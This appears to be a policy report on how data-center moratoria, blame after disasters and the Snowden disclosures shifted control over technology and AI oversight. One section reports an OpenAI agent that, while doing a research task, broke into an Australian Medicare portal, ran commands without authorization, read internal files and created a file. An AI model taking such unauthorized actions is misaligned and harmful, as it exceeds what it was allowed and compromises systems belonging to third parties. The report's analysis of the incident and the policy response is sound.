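In Denver, a company built a 180,000-square-foot data center across the street from a park without a council vote, because the zoning already permitted it. In May 2026 the council passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. It was too late to stop that building but delayed two more that the company had planned for the same site, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. The mayor told the station in *Denver Mayor Mike Johnston says data center ban is possible* that the new rules could limit data centers by size, impact or location.

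Counts of these measures differ widely:

| Who counted | Period | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | To April 2026 | 222 | Pauses on data centers, solar, wind and batteries, some only proposed |
| National League of Cities | To August 2026 | At least 76 | Data center pauses and bans, including failed attempts |
| The Information | To July 2026 | More than 500 | Local restrictions on data centers |
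| Denver7 | To September 2026 | Nearly 500 | Data center pauses and bans, some since expired |

Bommarito's count is the easiest to check because he publishes his data and worked from about 4,400 original documents. His paper describes all 222 pauses as enacted, but his *Moratorium Nation* dataset (2026) lists 24 as pending or proposed and only 148 as in force. The League's tracker is clearly incomplete. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* says so, and Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 in Georgia alone. The Information's figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) puts the total at more than 300 in late October. These sources suggest that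 300 to 500 local governments have paused or banned data centers, and that fewer have a measure in force today.

Voters mostly support local limits on data centers. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count of 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The side that wanted tighter control of data centers won 46 of them.

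### Power and water, or fear of AI?

Few of these pauses look like responses to an AI incident. When Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause, it cited utility costs, the environment and the reliability of the power grid. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that opponents in North Carolina, where more than 30 local governments have paused construction, most often mention electricity, water, noise and the effect on neighborhoods. Solar farms and wind turbines have provoked the same kind of pause, though they raise no concerns about losing human control.

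The timing supports the same conclusion, because moratoria were rising before Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16. Davis and Olson chart 173 new ones in June 2026, against 8 in June 2025. The Information's count kept rising in July, but many of the July measures must already have been under discussion, since local governments usually have to give notice and hold a hearing before adopting them.

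But the official reasons probably understate people's worries about AI. Bommarito advises local officials to document a threat to public health, safety or welfare, because courts look for one, so a council that feared AI would have good reason to write about water and noise. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* cites an exit poll which found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data center in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or slow construction, presents the building boom as a corporate power grab. Distrust of AI and its makers seems to add support to a movement that began over electricity bills.

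An accident at a visible site can lead local governments to pause similar projects. After a major fire at the Moss Landing battery storage plant in California in January 2025, local governments in California and New York paused battery projects. An AI incident that damaged a town's water system might have a similar effect. The Hugging Face breach happened on servers, so no town could point to a site it didn't want built nearby.

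### How much the pauses stop

So far the pauses have stopped very little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center projects, estimated in September that only 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with restrictions faced delay. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) By October its estimate was 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, or 11 percent, spread over three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. A pause delays a project only if it covers the site, withholds a permit the developer still needs, and lasts past the date the developer needs that permit. Most pauses don't meet all three conditions.

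Some local moratoriums end before they have much effect. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May and withdrew it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, 59 percent never define what they restrict. Permanent bans carry more legal risk. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts will strike down nearly any absolute ban, because a data center is a legal use of land. Voters in Monterey Park, California, nonetheless approved one, with 88 percent in favor.

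Developers can also go elsewhere. If n places would suit a project and each refuses it with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(every place refuses) = pⁿ

A single town's veto decides where a data center goes much more often than whether anybody builds it. If ten suitable places each had an 80 percent chance of refusing (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse is only about 11 percent. The true chance would be higher because councils copy one another. The veto mostly gives the town bargaining power. St. Louis, for example, obtained about $15 million in community benefits in return for supporting a project.

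The pauses could give hundreds of local governments a say over land while leaving control of computing capacity with fewer companies. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that operating data centers and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. The companies that own or rent them gain an advantage over newcomers.

### When a whole state stops

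A developer cannot avoid a statewide freeze by moving to the next county, as it can with a local one. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium, an order pausing environmental permits for large data centers. SemiAnalysis estimates that it has delayed nearly a gigawatt of capacity.

Texas went further without passing a law. On August 3, on Governor Greg Abbott's orders, the state began auditing projects waiting to connect to its power grid and halted new data center connections in the meantime. On September 21 it also froze environmental permits, which stopped developers from getting around the halt by building their own power plants. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect Texas to supply close to 30 percent of the 62 gigawatts the United States would otherwise add in 2028. That share is about 18 gigawatts,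 eight times what all the local pauses were holding up in October. Much of that capacity could still be added on time if the freeze ends soon. But Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, wants to halt new data centers until the legislature passes laws to protect residents, according to The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов*.

The Texas freeze began less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, but the audit concerned the power grid, not the safety of AI models.

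A statewide moratorium gives the state power over construction and can take it away from towns. Maine's legislature passed one that would have blocked a data center in the town of Jay. The governor vetoed it because the project had strong local support. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, local governments may not impose moratoria, but a new state law requires developers to get the local government's consent before the state issues its permits (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

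## What happens when the government is blamed

States and cities gain power over AI when Congress leaves a subject alone. A national government could also lose power it already has if the public holds it responsible for an AI incident. Higgs's ratchet requires people to see government as their rescuer, and they may not want the agency they blame to lead the response. Yet many agencies have gained money and authority after their own failures.

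### Competing accounts of a crisis

After a crisis, officials and their critics usually promote rival accounts of what happened, what caused it and who was responsible. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) calls this a *framing contest*. Both sides try to escape blame, strengthen their political position and defend the policies they favor. The book chapter *Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008) notes the argument that a crisis can also make existing relationships of power and authority seem less legitimate.

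An explanation of what caused an incident usually implies a remedy. Suppose a government agency tests and approves a model, which then helps someone attack a hospital. If the agency had too few skilled staff, it needs a bigger budget. If the developer hid its own test results, the agency needs the power to inspect the developer. If the agency was too close to the developer, somebody else should do the testing. Critics could blame the agency under any of these explanations, but only the last implies that it should lose authority.

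When several bodies share responsibility, each can also point to another. Blame may then be spread so thinly that none of them loses anything.

### Who got the blame for Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. City, state and federal officials were each responsible for part of the slow response, and they blamed one another. About a week later, a Gallup poll for CNN and *USA Today* asked about 600 adults who was most responsible for the problems in the city. Thirty-eight percent said no one was really to blame, 25 percent named state and local officials, 18 percent named federal agencies, and 13 percent named President George W. Bush.

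The political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo ran an experiment to find out what affects this blame. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults in May 2006, according to START, a terrorism research consortium. They varied whether people saw the officials' party affiliations and job titles. Party labels led people to put more blame on officials of the other party, which *Crisis and Confidence* (Simmons 2019) describes as predictable. Job titles led people to judge officials more by what each had been responsible for. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra 2008) found that job titles shifted Republicans' and Democrats' judgments in the same direction.

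The experiment was small, with 397 people. If half saw a party label and half did not, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. People had also had nine months to make up their minds about Katrina. The results are good evidence that party labels can shift blame, but not of how much they would shift it in the first days after an incident.

Job titles help people assign blame only if they know what each job involves. Someone who reads "director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency" can guess what that person should have done after a hurricane. There is no equivalent job for AI yet, as the improvised restriction on Fable 5 showed, so party labels would probably influence blame more after an AI incident than they did after Katrina.

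Politicians can also shift blame from one level of government to another. After Hurricane Katrina, national politicians argued that Louisiana had been slow to ask for help. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found evidence that this worked. People who followed the news more closely were more likely to think the state's failure had greatly delayed federal aid. The link was strongest among Republicans, whose party held the White House. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people who follow the news closely may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they blame.

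If Louisiana was at fault for not asking, the obvious remedy was to let the president act without being asked. Congress did that in October 2006 by making it easier for the president to use troops, including the National Guard, to restore order after a disaster. Governors of both parties objected, and Congress repealed the change in January 2008. Blaming Louisiana helped consolidate power in Washington for a little over a year, until the other states, which Katrina had not discredited, won it back.

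### Four ways to be implicated

A government's role in an AI incident can go beyond failing to help. It might have directed or used the system, approved its release, or known of a danger and stayed silent.

| What the government did | Proposals that would lose support | Who could take over the function |
|---|---|---|
| Directed the system | A national AI project, or secret exemptions for the military | Legislators, courts or outside boards that have to approve such work |
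| Used the system | Wider use of AI in official decisions | Human staff, courts or a separate data protection authority |
| Cleared it for release | A single federal agency that licenses every model | Foreign or state regulators, or independent testers |
| Knew of a danger and stayed silent | Confidential incident reports to one agency | Several agencies, outside researchers and the public, who would all get the reports |

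Authority has sometimes moved in these directions after earlier scandals. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service ran a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis. In 1974, after a reporter had exposed the study, Congress required universities and hospitals with federal research money to set up boards to review experiments on people. The federal government still wrote the rules, but many separate institutions could now stop a study.

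When a government has used a faulty system, the results have been mixed. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that scored people by risk. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and two years later the country's independent data protection authority set up a department to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to wrongly demand welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, but Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, kept its role. A 2025 audit found the agency had still not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

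Aviation offers the closest parallel to a government that clears a dangerous AI model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. Congress then strengthened the FAA at home by giving it more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf. But the FAA lost some authority abroad. Europe's regulator did its own review instead of relying on the FAA's, and let the plane fly again two months after the FAA did, with extra conditions.

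British officials assured the public for years during the "mad cow disease" epidemic that beef was safe. In 1996, ministers acknowledged that the disease had probably spread to people. In 2000, a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which had also been promoting farming. France kept its own ban on British beef after the European Union lifted its ban. As with the 737 MAX, foreign governments relied less on assurances from the government that was blamed.

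### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

Australia's government was implicated more weakly in June 2026, when an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a government website. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program that Services Australia also runs. It got the server to carry out instructions without a password, then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

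The government was the victim, but its defenses and its handling of the breach were open to criticism. The audit report *Management of cyber security incidents* (2024) had found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant cyber incident. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner." He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

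Emails and text messages released in parliament show how slowly the news traveled inside the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

- **June 19.** The agent enters the portal, in the early morning Australian time.
- **August 12.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach.
- **September 10.** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff see the message almost 36 hours later.
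- **September 15.** The agency confirms the weakness, rates its impact "low" and takes the portal offline.
- **September 18.** A senior official says he will ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement."
- **September 19.** The prime minister's office hears of the breach.
- **September 24.** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public.

Parts of the government thus knew about two weeks before the public did. OpenAI's own delay was far longer, and officials spent some of those two weeks checking what the agent had done. Still, critics could have accused both the company and the government of keeping quiet.

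Albanese mainly blamed OpenAI. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that he called the breach and the late notice "unacceptable," but ordered an inquiry that would also examine how Australia's own security agencies had missed the intrusion. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable," while others had wider complaints.

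| Who | What they criticized | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Walsh, AI researcher | An industry that "needs to grow up fast" | More government control, and prosecution like that of a human hacker |
| Rebecca Johnson, AI evaluation expert | The lack of any federal oversight of AI models | A government office to oversee testing, with regular updates from companies |
| Prins Ralston, head of a technology workers' society | Plans that overlook who will do the work | Clear skill requirements for people who test models and investigate incidents |
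| Jason Kwon, OpenAI | OpenAI's own delay | Mandatory incident reports, and more spending on website security |

Walsh's remarks come from TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), and Johnson's from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. None of these four wanted the government to have less authority over AI. Those who faulted it thought it had done too little and wanted it to do more.

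The government agreed with them. On November 10 it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies. Companies would have to report cyber incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models by the government's own AI Safety Institute. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the review showed that the agencies in charge of cybersecurity were "among the best in the world."

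Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the emails and text messages, but the government released them only on November 23, after announcing its response. By then, the government's own account, which mainly blamed a foreign company, had shaped the remedy.

The breach may have changed less than this suggests, though it gave the government a strong argument for its existing plans. Australia had already planned to introduce AI laws from 2027, and it had created an Office of AI in July, before it knew about the agent.

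The new regulator would consolidate power in the national government within Australia, but it would disperse oversight of American labs worldwide because, if parliament passes the law, one more government could inspect and punish them.

### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Many Americans distrusted the government on AI before any of these breaches. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. An incident that discredited the government would therefore not automatically make people turn to the companies.

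In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent answered "a lot" or "some." In the United States, only 44 percent did, including 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats. The partisan gap fits the Katrina experiment, since Republicans held the White House at the time of the survey. If many people judge the government by who runs it, some of the opposition to a federal regulator after an incident could disappear when the presidency passes to the other party.

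In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technology and national security, asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety. About seven in ten chose independent experts, well above the shares who chose the government or the AI companies themselves.

This preference could disperse control over oversight, depending on what "independent" means. An expert might work for a university that nobody in government or industry can overrule, or for an auditor licensed by a federal agency and paid by the lab it audits. People who chose independent experts in a poll may have had either in mind. The questions were also about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whom people would trust after the government had caused an incident.

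### Why blamed agencies often gain power

The Medicare breach fits a common pattern in which a government responds to its own failure by giving its agencies more money or authority. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress gave much more money to the intelligence agencies that had failed to uncover the plot. After Katrina, it gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency more authority instead of abolishing it. Australia had already responded in a similar way after hackers took the personal data of millions of customers from the phone company Optus and the insurer Medibank in 2022. AFP's *Australia admits cyber defences 'inadequate' as medical hack hits millions* (2022) reports that the government admitted the country's safeguards had fallen short. Világgazdaság's *Megreformálják a kiberbiztonsági szabályokat Ausztráliában* (2023) reports that in February 2023 Albanese announced a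 cybersecurity coordinator, supported by a new office in the Home Affairs ministry, to manage responses to attacks and guide government spending.

In these cases, people mostly blamed the government for lacking money, information or coordination, so the remedy was to supply what was missing. Agencies lose functions more often when people think they had a conflict of interest. Britain's agriculture ministry was supposed to both help farmers sell food and judge whether it was safe. The US Minerals Management Service collected revenue from oil companies and policed their safety, and the government broke it up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Commerce Department could face a similar charge after an AI incident, because it promotes American exports and would help make the rules under the FRONTIER Act.

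Taking a job away from an agency does not necessarily disperse control. The bodies that replaced the Minerals Management Service stayed under the same cabinet secretary. Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator that many people blamed for failures in the 2008 financial crisis, and other federal regulators took over its work in 2011. That left one fewer regulator, so the punishment consolidated control.

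Control dispersed where people outside the blamed government's chain of command could do the reviewing. Universities and hospitals had researchers who could judge experiments, and European officials had engineers who could review a plane. Few governments can yet test a frontier model without the developer's help. If a US agency approved a model that then caused a disaster, foreign regulators might distrust its next approval but have no test results of their own.

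Whether an agency loses authority also depends on what evidence its critics can get. The Tuskegee study ended because its critics got documents to a reporter, while Australia's government did not release its full review of the Medicare breach. Governments are likely to classify much of their most sensitive AI work, especially for the military. Critics would find it hard to take authority away from an agency over a failure they could not document.

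## How the Snowden disclosures spread encryption and data localization

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Many people blamed the government for what the documents revealed, but the NSA kept most of its legal powers. The bigger changes came from technology companies, which encrypted their users' data, and from foreign governments, some of which wanted data stored on their own territory.

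### What Snowden disclosed

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. A day later the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine US internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. In October the *Post* reported that the NSA and its British partner were also copying data from the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centers, without the companies' knowledge.

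The government lost trust partly because it had denied some of this. In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no.

The companies lost trust because PRISM made them look like willing partners. They said they handed over data only when the law required it, but secrecy orders stopped them from saying how often it did. Foreign customers had the most reason to worry, since US law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans. DGA Group's *Data Localization* describes how the disclosures, which included reports of taps on the phones of the German chancellor and the French president, changed opinion in Europe and raised suspicions about American companies.

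### Encryption and data localization

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Encryption in transit* protects data travelling between two machines, such as a phone and an email company's server. The server unscrambles the data on arrival, so the company can still read it. HTTPS, the form that websites use, stops people on the network from reading or altering a page, but they can still see how much data passes and often which site it comes from.

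With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys. The company carries the message without being able to read it.

| Protection | Can someone tapping the cable read the message? | Can the company read it? | What a government can get from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | The message |
| In transit | No | Yes | The message |
| End-to-end | No | No | Who wrote to whom and when, plus any unprotected backups |

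*Data localization* is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. It doesn't encrypt the data, so a company that moves a Brazilian's emails from Virginia to São Paulo can read them as easily as before, but the Brazilian police can now go to the building where they are stored. Localization also fits poorly with how the internet routes data. As Fraser (2016) explains, the network sends data along the most efficient path regardless of borders, so even a message between neighbors may leave the country.

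### How the companies responded

In 2012, Google approved a plan to encrypt the links between its data centers, and it sped up the plan in June 2013. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links by the end of March 2014. Anyone tapping those cables now got mostly scrambled data. To read it, the US government had to go to the companies, which could challenge a demand in court.

Apple went further in September 2014 with new iPhone software that encrypted most of a phone's contents using a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple said it could no longer unlock such phones for the police. From late 2015 Google required most new high-performance Android phones to encrypt their contents by default. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the government dropped the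 case the next month after an outside party found another way into the phone.

Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp finished its move to end-to-end encryption in April 2016. Its more than one billion users got the protection without changing a setting. The encryption method came from Open Whisper Systems, a small group that published its code for anyone to use.

WhatsApp's decision dispersed control over the content of messages, because each conversation now had its own keys and WhatsApp held none of them. But WhatsApp still ran the service and could see who wrote to whom. Governments could also still block the whole service. Between December 2015 and July 2016, Brazilian judges ordered phone companies three times to block WhatsApp because it had not handed over data for criminal cases.

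### How much web encryption owes to Snowden

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, tracks the spread of HTTPS using data from browsers, websites and one internet link.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of web traffic on a network link in Japan | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% (January 2017) |
| 100 top sites outside Google: HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
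| About a million active sites: HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
| The same million: HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |

Reported levels of HTTPS use differ because they measure different things. Japan uses HTTPS less than most countries, and people spend much of their time on a few large sites that adopted it early. By February 2017, most browsing on desktop computers was encrypted. By 2020, more than 80 percent of pages opened in Firefox used HTTPS, according to figures published by the certificate provider Let's Encrypt.

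In 2016 Clapper, citing an NSA estimate, said that Snowden had brought the spread of commercial encryption forward by seven years. The NSA did not publish its calculation, and it had an obvious interest in emphasizing the harm Snowden had done.

Some evidence suggests that the disclosures had a large effect. Felt and colleagues write that industry-wide efforts to promote HTTPS arose after surveillance and tampering came to public attention. In May 2014 the main internet standards body declared that pervasive monitoring is an attack and that engineers should design their systems to resist it.

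But encryption was already spreading. Gmail had used HTTPS by default since 2010. Earlier scans, which Felt and colleagues cite, found that the number of top sites with certificates grew by 23 percent between 2012 and 2013, mostly before anyone had heard of Snowden. (A certificate is a file that vouches for a website's identity, and HTTPS needs one.)

Smaller sites were slower to adopt HTTPS because certificates cost money and owners had to install and renew them. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, attributes the delay to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. Hosting companies often sold HTTPS as a premium extra, according to Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, and sites that relied on advertising delayed switching because unencrypted ads on an encrypted page triggered browser warnings.

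Let's Encrypt removed much of the expense and effort by issuing certificates free and automatically. Its parent organization was founded in May 2013, a few weeks before the first disclosures, and the service opened to the public in December 2015. By January 2017 it had more than 20 million active certificates. Among the million sites in the table, HTTPS availability rose from 30 to 34 percent between April and October 2016, or about 0.6 percentage points a month, and then to 40 percent by early February 2017, or about 1.7 points a month. This faster growth began more than three years after the disclosures but only about a year after Let's Encrypt opened.

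Browsers also pushed websites to encrypt by reserving some features for HTTPS sites. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome started warning people who were about to type a password into an unencrypted page. The US government adopted HTTPS too. 18F (2017), a federal technology office, found that a White House policy had raised HTTPS from a clear minority to a clear majority of the executive branch's websites. By then, the government was ahead of the private sector in protecting web traffic.

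A comparison of countries doesn't settle the matter. Germans were especially angry about the NSA, and of the 13 countries that Felt and colleagues compared, Germany had the highest share of popular sites supporting HTTPS, at 86 percent. But the United States was at 81 percent and Russia at 80, and Indians used HTTPS for slightly more of their browsing than Germans did. The comparison also covers only 2017, so it can't show which countries were ahead before 2013.

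The Snowden disclosures probably explain most of the hurry to encrypt at large companies in 2013 and 2014, but much less of what small sites did later. The large companies mattered more to ordinary users. Thompson, Savage and colleagues noted that even in April 2018, most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS.

### Russia, Brazil and the European Union

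Russia, which had given Snowden asylum, passed a localization law in July 2014. Since September 2015, companies that collect personal data about Russian citizens have had to keep it in databases inside Russia. LinkedIn did not comply, and Russia blocked it in November 2016. A 2016 law required phone companies and online services to keep the content of users' messages for up to six months and help the security service decrypt them.

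Russia had been tightening its control of the internet since 2012, when it set up a national blacklist of websites. The NSA's spying gave it a respectable argument for storing data where its own security service could reach it. This fits Higgs's view that officials in a crisis mostly turn to plans they already have.

Brazil had a stronger grievance, because journalists reported that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. Her government added a clause to an internet bill that would have let it require companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but dropped the clause in March 2014 to get the bill through the lower house of Congress. The law that passed in April instead applies Brazilian privacy rules to data that companies, including foreign ones, collect in Brazil, wherever they store it.

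In the European Union (EU), the challenge came through the courts. The Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000 let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow privacy principles, and more than 4,000 companies relied on it. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could get it. The authority refused to investigate, saying that Safe Harbor settled the question. On October 6, 2015, the EU's highest court struck down the European Commission decision behind Safe Harbor. The court held that letting authorities read people's communications on a generalized basis violates the core of the right to privacy. It also held that national data protection authorities must be free to examine such complaints even if the Commission has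 approved the transfers.

The ruling dispersed oversight, because every national authority could now question transfers to the United States. It didn't require anyone to store data in Europe. Companies switched to standard contracts that the Commission had approved, and a replacement for Safe Harbor followed in 2016. The court struck down the replacement too in 2020, and a third arrangement began in 2023.

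In November 2015 Microsoft announced a cloud service in Germany meant to give Europeans' data better protection. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest phone company, would control access to customers' data, and Microsoft could not reach it without the subsidiary's permission. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, which suggests that few Europeans thought the added protection was worth the higher price and missing features.

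### How many localization laws there are

The number of data localization measures depends on how they are defined. Hill (2014), in *The Growth of Data Localization Post-Snowden*, included policies that limit the storage, movement or processing of data to particular places or companies. Chander and Lê (2015), in *Data Nationalism*, counted anything that specifically hinders transfers abroad, including consent requirements and taxes on data exports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes localization, also counts indirect restrictions, but ITIF (2021) leaves out ordinary privacy laws that only hold a company responsible if someone misuses data abroad. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a study for the OECD, counted only explicit requirements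 to store or process data within the country.

| Source | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 67 measures in 35 countries (2017) | 144 measures in 62 countries (2021) |
| Del Giovane and colleagues | About half the later total (2015) | 96 measures in 40 countries (early 2023) |

Both counts roughly doubled. The OECD's later total of 96 is lower than ITIF's 144 only because the OECD uses a narrower definition, so the difference doesn't indicate a decline in data localization.

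Del Giovane and colleagues sort data localization measures by strictness. The mildest require a company to keep a copy of its data in the country, as Sweden does with accounting records. A few, such as Australia's law on electronic health records, require local storage but allow transfers under clear conditions. The strictest ban transfers or allow them only case by case. These strictest measures make up more than two thirds of the total, with a share of 91 percent in countries outside the OECD and 35 percent in those inside it.

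The Snowden disclosures can't have caused most of these measures. About half already existed by 2015, and many concern tax records, bank supervision or gambling. Governments give several reasons for localization, including privacy, access for regulators and support for local industry, and the stated reason may not be the real one. Some countries also loosened their rules. Denmark dropped a local storage rule for accounts in 2015 and now requires only that officials can access them. The disclosures probably encouraged some of the laws of 2014 and 2015, but counting laws can't show which ones would have passed anyway.

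Localization is also a weak defense against foreign spies. The NSA needs no court order for much of its spying outside the United States, so moving data abroad can remove a legal obstacle. Since 2018, US law has explicitly required American companies to hand over data under a valid order, wherever they store it. The EU's foreign policy research institute, EUISS (2025), notes that localization alone doesn't sufficiently protect European data from foreign intelligence agencies. The European Commission therefore asked for a cloud security standard whose highest level would be open only to providers with European headquarters and majority European ownership.

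### What Congress took from the NSA

Congress took two years to respond. In July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to stop the NSA from collecting phone records in bulk. The NSA was collecting them under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The House passed a replacement, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 to 88, but on May 23 the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to end debate in the Senate. Section 215 then lapsed, and the Senate passed the bill on June 2 by 67 to 32.

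The act ended bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain those connected to a specific person, account or device. The act also allowed outside lawyers to argue before the secret surveillance court and required the government to publish the court's important opinions, at least in part.

Krehbiel's model helps explain why this reform passed. Deadlock normally preserves existing policy, but it ends a power that has an expiration date. Supporters of surveillance therefore needed 60 senators and accepted limits to get them. Without the deadline, a few senators could probably have kept bulk collection going.

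Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the legal basis for PRISM, survived the disclosures. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Messages that Americans send to those targets enter the same databases, and agents can search for those Americans there without a warrant. The NSA also kept its power to spy overseas under a 1981 presidential order, largely without court supervision. In 2013 the government had 89,138 targets under Section 702. It now has nearly 350,000 a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Encryption hasn't made the program useless, though the number of targets is a poor measure of how much the agencies can read.

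The dispute has continued because Section 702 has an expiration date. In April 2026, Republican defections in the House defeated extensions of five years and of 18 months. Congress then passed a short extension to June 12. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that members of both parties voted down another extension when that one ran out. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) describes a debate over the practical effects of a lapse. The surveillance court approves the program for up to a year at a time, and its approvals can outlast the statute.

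### The losses American cloud companies expected

Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, an ITIF report, predicted that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. The method was simple:

Loss = size of the foreign market × (expected US share − US share after the disclosures)

For 2016, Castro expected a foreign market of $113.9 billion and a US share of 75 percent. The high estimate assumed that the share would fall to 55 percent, a loss of $22.8 billion that year and nearly two thirds of the three-year total. This assumption rested mainly on a survey of members of an industry group in June and July 2013. Ten percent of those outside the United States said they had canceled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56 percent said they would be less likely to use one. They responded in the first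 weeks of the scandal, and many people don't follow through on what they say in surveys.

The research firm Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* soon put the possible loss much higher, at $180 billion. More than half of it would fall on non-American companies as customers realized that other governments spied too. The article called a loss that large "probably unrealistic" because most businesses valued the services more than they feared spying.

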